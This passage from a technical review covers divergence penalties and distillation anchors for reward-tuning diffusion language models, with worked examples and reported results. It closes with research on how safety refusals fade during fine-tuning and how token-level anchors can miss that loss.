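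The anchor has to compare the two models at different amounts of masking. If tuning makes all four combinations of the city words equally likely, the models' predictions still match when both words are masked. They differ only when one word is visible, because the base model always follows "San" with "Diego" and the tuned model does so half the time.

Another option is to replace the log-likelihood with its lower bound, the ELBO. For a masked model, the ELBO is the average of (1/t) · Σ log p(x_n | x_t) over random masks, where t is the probability of masking each token and the sum covers the masked tokens. It equals the average log-probability of the answer over all orders of generating its tokens one at a time.

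That average can change even when the answer's probability does not. Suppose a two-token answer has probability 0.5 when filled in left to right and 0.1 when filled in right to left. A sampler that picks the order at random produces it 30% of the time. If tuning changes both probabilities to 0.3, the answer still appears 30% of the time, but the ELBO rises from −1.50 to −1.20.

The formula that turns ELBOs into a penalty also matters. Let ℓ be the tuned model's ELBO minus the base model's for one answer. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compares three standard estimators of KL:

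| Penalty | Result in training | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | Collapse | With exact likelihoods, its gradient averages to zero over the model's own samples |
| ℓ²/2 | Stable | Its gradient matches the KL gradient on average |
| e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | Unstable | At ℓ = −10 it is about 22,000, compared with 50 for ℓ²/2 |

*MDPO* (2025) reports little difference between the last two in preliminary experiments, so the instability may depend on how large ℓ becomes. The ELBO is practical for large runs, and *LLaDA2.1* (2026) uses it for reinforcement learning on long texts. The reward update can also avoid using a sequence likelihood by assigning credit to individual denoising steps, as in *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (Kunde, Doudi and colleagues, 2026).

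A distillation anchor trains the tuned model to reproduce a frozen copy's predictions. *GDSD* penalises the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the sampled answer, given a partly masked version of it. The loss sums the differences over tokens before squaring, so a rise of 2 on one token cancels a fall of 2 on another whenever the mask hides both, whereas per-token KL would count both changes.

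With this method, Dream-7B's average accuracy on Sudoku reached 91.4%, compared with 71.8% for the best ELBO-based method. But the experiments test each model on the kind of task it trained on, so they give little evidence of how well the anchor preserves other skills.

### Outcome-routed distillation

Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026) provide a more useful test in *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*. They first trained DiffusionGemma to imitate three teachers, one each for maths, tool calling and a mixed set of text tasks. They then used the resulting checkpoint as the reference for the next stage.

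In that stage, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a program checks them. What happens next depends on the results:

- **Some answers pass.** Training raises the log-probabilities of tokens in the better answers and lowers those in the worse ones.
- **All fail, but a teacher succeeds.** The model learns from the teacher's token distributions.
- **All pass, or the teacher fails too.** Training skips the prompt.

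The mixed text tasks have no pass-or-fail check, so they use only distillation.

The update for mixed results avoids the usual ratio between the new and old models' probabilities. Lu and colleagues found that replaying the same diffusion computation in 16-bit arithmetic changed log-probabilities by about 0.1 nat, so an unchanged model could appear to have a ratio of e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 instead of 1. If each of 256 tokens had an independent error of that size, the error for the whole block would typically be 1.6 nats, or a factor of five in the ratio. Developers can measure the noise floor of their anchor by computing the penalty between two runs of the same frozen model.

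The anchor is KL(reference, tuned) over the full vocabulary, computed on the noisy texts in the training batch. At every step, the code sets the anchor's weight so that its gradient is one tenth as long as the main gradient. Before this scaling, the anchor's gradient was between 0.22 and 47.8 times as long as the main one, so the weight had to vary by a factor of 216. A fixed weight chosen at the median step would have made the anchor's gradient range from 1% to 290% of the main one's length.

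The scaling keeps the balance steady, but it also prevents the anchor from getting stronger as the model moves away. Even when the anchor directly opposes the main gradient, it cancels only a tenth of that gradient. Like the normalised pull in Drifting Preference Optimization, the anchor slows a steady push from the reward but does not limit total drift.

| Test | DiffusionGemma | Reference | Routed training, no anchor | Routed training, anchor |
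|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 24 denoising steps | 53.6 | 70.2 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Maths, 24 steps | 65.6 | 72.5 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| Maths, 48 steps | 66.3 | 73.4 | 70.7 | 69.9 |
| Multi-turn tool use | 55.0 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 64.5 |

Lu and colleagues also tested general knowledge on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the one tuned without the anchor scored 0.71 points below DiffusionGemma, and the one tuned with it scored 0.27 points above. When they answered directly, both tuned models gained about 13 points. A developer who tested only direct answers would have missed the small loss in the model tuned without the anchor.

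Something other than the anchor may have restored it. To fit the anchor in memory, Lu and colleagues left out the maths and tool-calling teachers, so the anchored model could not learn from them when every answer failed. The unanchored run had done so for 1.8% of maths prompts and 0.6% of tool-calling prompts. These shares are small, but so are the differences between the two runs. The runs also trained on different maths prompts.

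The 0.98-point difference in reasoning accuracy is larger than the 0.19-point gap between two seeds of a related recipe, so it is probably not just seed noise. The maths differences, +0.33 and −0.82 points, are well within that recipe's seed variation of more than two points. Repeating the unanchored run without the two teachers and with the same prompts would isolate the anchor's effect.

The related recipe replaced the maths reward with imitation of the reference. Its maths scores still ended 1.5 to 2.1 points below the reference on one seed and up to 4.0 points below on the other. Training may have been incomplete, or the tool-calling reward may have interfered, since all the tasks share the same weights.

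### One-step text generators

In *Coupling Models for One-Step Discrete Generation*, Peng, Bose and colleagues (2026) introduce a model that produces a whole sequence in one pass. They first train an encoder that maps each training sequence to a noise vector z, then train a generator to recover the sequence from z. The generator uses the same z to give a separate token distribution at every position. The probability of a text given z is easy to compute, but its overall probability requires averaging over every possible z.

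For reward tuning, they add a loss that matches the tuned generator's token scores or distributions to those of the frozen original. If the loss is a KL divergence for the same z, the chain rule gives

KL(outputs) ≤ E_z Σ KL(p_tuned(· | z), p_base(· | z)),

where the sum covers all positions. This is a computable limit that one-step image generators lack. Each noise vector gives them a single image, so the corresponding KL is infinite as soon as that image changes. The limit can still be far too high, for example if tuning only swaps which noise vectors lead to which texts.

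Peng and colleagues tested reward tuning on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, not on text. The tuned model drew the requested digit 99.5% of the time with an FID of 5.09, while a multi-step masked diffusion model did so 99.7% of the time with an FID of 8.82. This compares two kinds of tuned generator, so it does not measure the anchor's contribution.

### When KL ignores meaning

Even for ordinary language models, KL divergence has the weakness that it treats a near-synonym like any other token. Suppose the base model's next-token probabilities are 0.90 for "big", 0.05 for "large" and 0.05 for "green". If tuning swaps the probabilities of "big" and "large", the KL divergence is 2.46. Swapping "big" and "green" instead gives the same value.

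*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a Wasserstein distance between the two models' next-token distributions. Moving probability from one token to another adds the amount moved times the distance between the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the reference model. Unlike W2, this version does not square the distances. If "large" is 0.2 from "big" and "green" is 1 from both, moving a probability of 0.85 from "big" to "large" adds 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, and moving it from "big" to "green" adds 0.85 × 1 = 0.85.

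To use this in training, they need a penalty for each token the model samples. The dual form of the distance provides one:

W(p, q) = max Σ φ_i p_i + Σ ψ_j q_j, subject to φ_i + ψ_j ≤ C_ij,

where p and q are the tuned and reference distributions and C_ij is the distance between tokens i and j. The number φ_i acts as a price for putting probability on token i, and training subtracts β · φ_i from the reward whenever the model samples that token. In the example, the price is 0 for "big", 0.2 for "large" after the first swap, and 1 for "green" after the second. The KL penalty for the newly favoured token would be log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 in both cases.

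Na and colleagues add a smoothing term so that the Sinkhorn algorithm can find the transport problem's dual variables by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. They also keep only each token's 512 nearest neighbours and each model's 128 most likely tokens. Training steps take 2.5% longer than with KL.

GPT-4 compared answers from two tuned versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one using Wasserstein distance and the other KL divergence. The Wasserstein version won 60.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.6% on dialogue. With the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, it won only 53.2% on summaries, about one standard error above an even split if that test also used 250 comparisons. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the smaller Wasserstein model scored 4.27 and the KL version scored 4.00. A model tuned with another divergence that ignores meaning scored 4.26, so embedding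 distances may not explain the gain.

These comparisons use each method's best penalty strength and do not match the models on reward, so they show that the answers were better but not that the model drifted less. After training on summarization, the Wasserstein model's ten most likely next tokens were closer to one another in meaning than the KL model's. Na and colleagues call this coherence, but it could also mean less variety.

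The embedding distance can also be small when the meaning has changed a lot. Embeddings often place words with opposite meanings close together because they appear in similar contexts. If "can" and "cannot" are close, swapping them reverses the meaning of a sentence but increases the distance only slightly, whereas KL would penalise the change heavily.

### When only sampled text is available

Sometimes developers have a base model's answers but neither its weights nor its probabilities, for example when it runs behind an interface that returns only text. They can still use those answers as an anchor, because

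KL(base, tuned) = E_base[log q(x)] − E_base[log p(x)],

and the first term does not depend on the tuned model. Training the tuned model to predict the base model's text therefore reduces this divergence. A diffusion language model can do the same by masking the text and learning to fill it in, which raises the ELBO instead of the exact likelihood.

Another option is to use the reward to weight each answer's denoising loss by exp(ψ · A), where A is the answer's advantage and ψ sets the strength of the weighting. *GDSD* shows that this is equivalent to distilling from a reward-tilted teacher. However, the method wastes much of the data because it gives little weight to answers with low advantages. At ψ = 2, an answer with an advantage of −1 gets about 1/55 the weight of one with an advantage of +1.

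Training on text sampled from the base model can transfer its common answers, style and variety on the prompts that developers collect. The samples do not show which other answers were nearly as likely, and they may miss rare behaviour. For example, a response that the base model gives 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples. Training on this text also does little to discourage new behaviour, because KL(base, tuned) barely increases when the tuned model starts giving kinds of responses that the base model does not.

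### Whether refusals survive

Lu and colleagues tested general knowledge and multi-turn tool use after tuning, but not whether the model refused harmful requests. Na and colleagues trained on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness but judged the dialogue answers only on helpfulness. Evidence about refusals comes from ordinary language models tuned without these anchors.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) argues that refusals fade easily because models learn them as stock phrases. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". In a training experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence.

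They then taught pretrained models to respond safely and continued training them on other data. One version learned fixed refusals, and another learned responses that explained the harm in each request. The table gives the share of harmful responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Model and type of refusal | After safety training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | 49% | 75% |
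| Qwen2.5-7B, specific to the request | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B, fixed | 24% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B, specific to the request | 11% | 70% |

Rates of harm ended lower with the specific refusals, but they also started lower. The increase in percentage points was slightly larger for Qwen and only slightly smaller for Mistral. Better refusals help, but they do not replace an anchor or a safety test. *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead tries to keep the internal activations associated with refusals stable during fine-tuning.

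A token-level anchor can easily miss a large drop in refusals. Suppose the base model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time and the tuned model 50%, so KL(tuned, base) is 1.61. If any visible token reveals whether the answer is a refusal, and both models then continue in the same way, their token predictions differ only when the whole answer is masked. For a 256-token answer, with the masking rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens in one of every 257 draws on average, so the average KL per masked token is only 0.006.

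Summing the KL over masked tokens and weighting it by 1/t, as in the ELBO, recovers the full 1.61 on average, but the estimate still depends on those rare draws. Developers can include harmful prompts with fully masked answers in every anchor batch. They should also count refusals in complete generated answers at each number of denoising steps users can choose.
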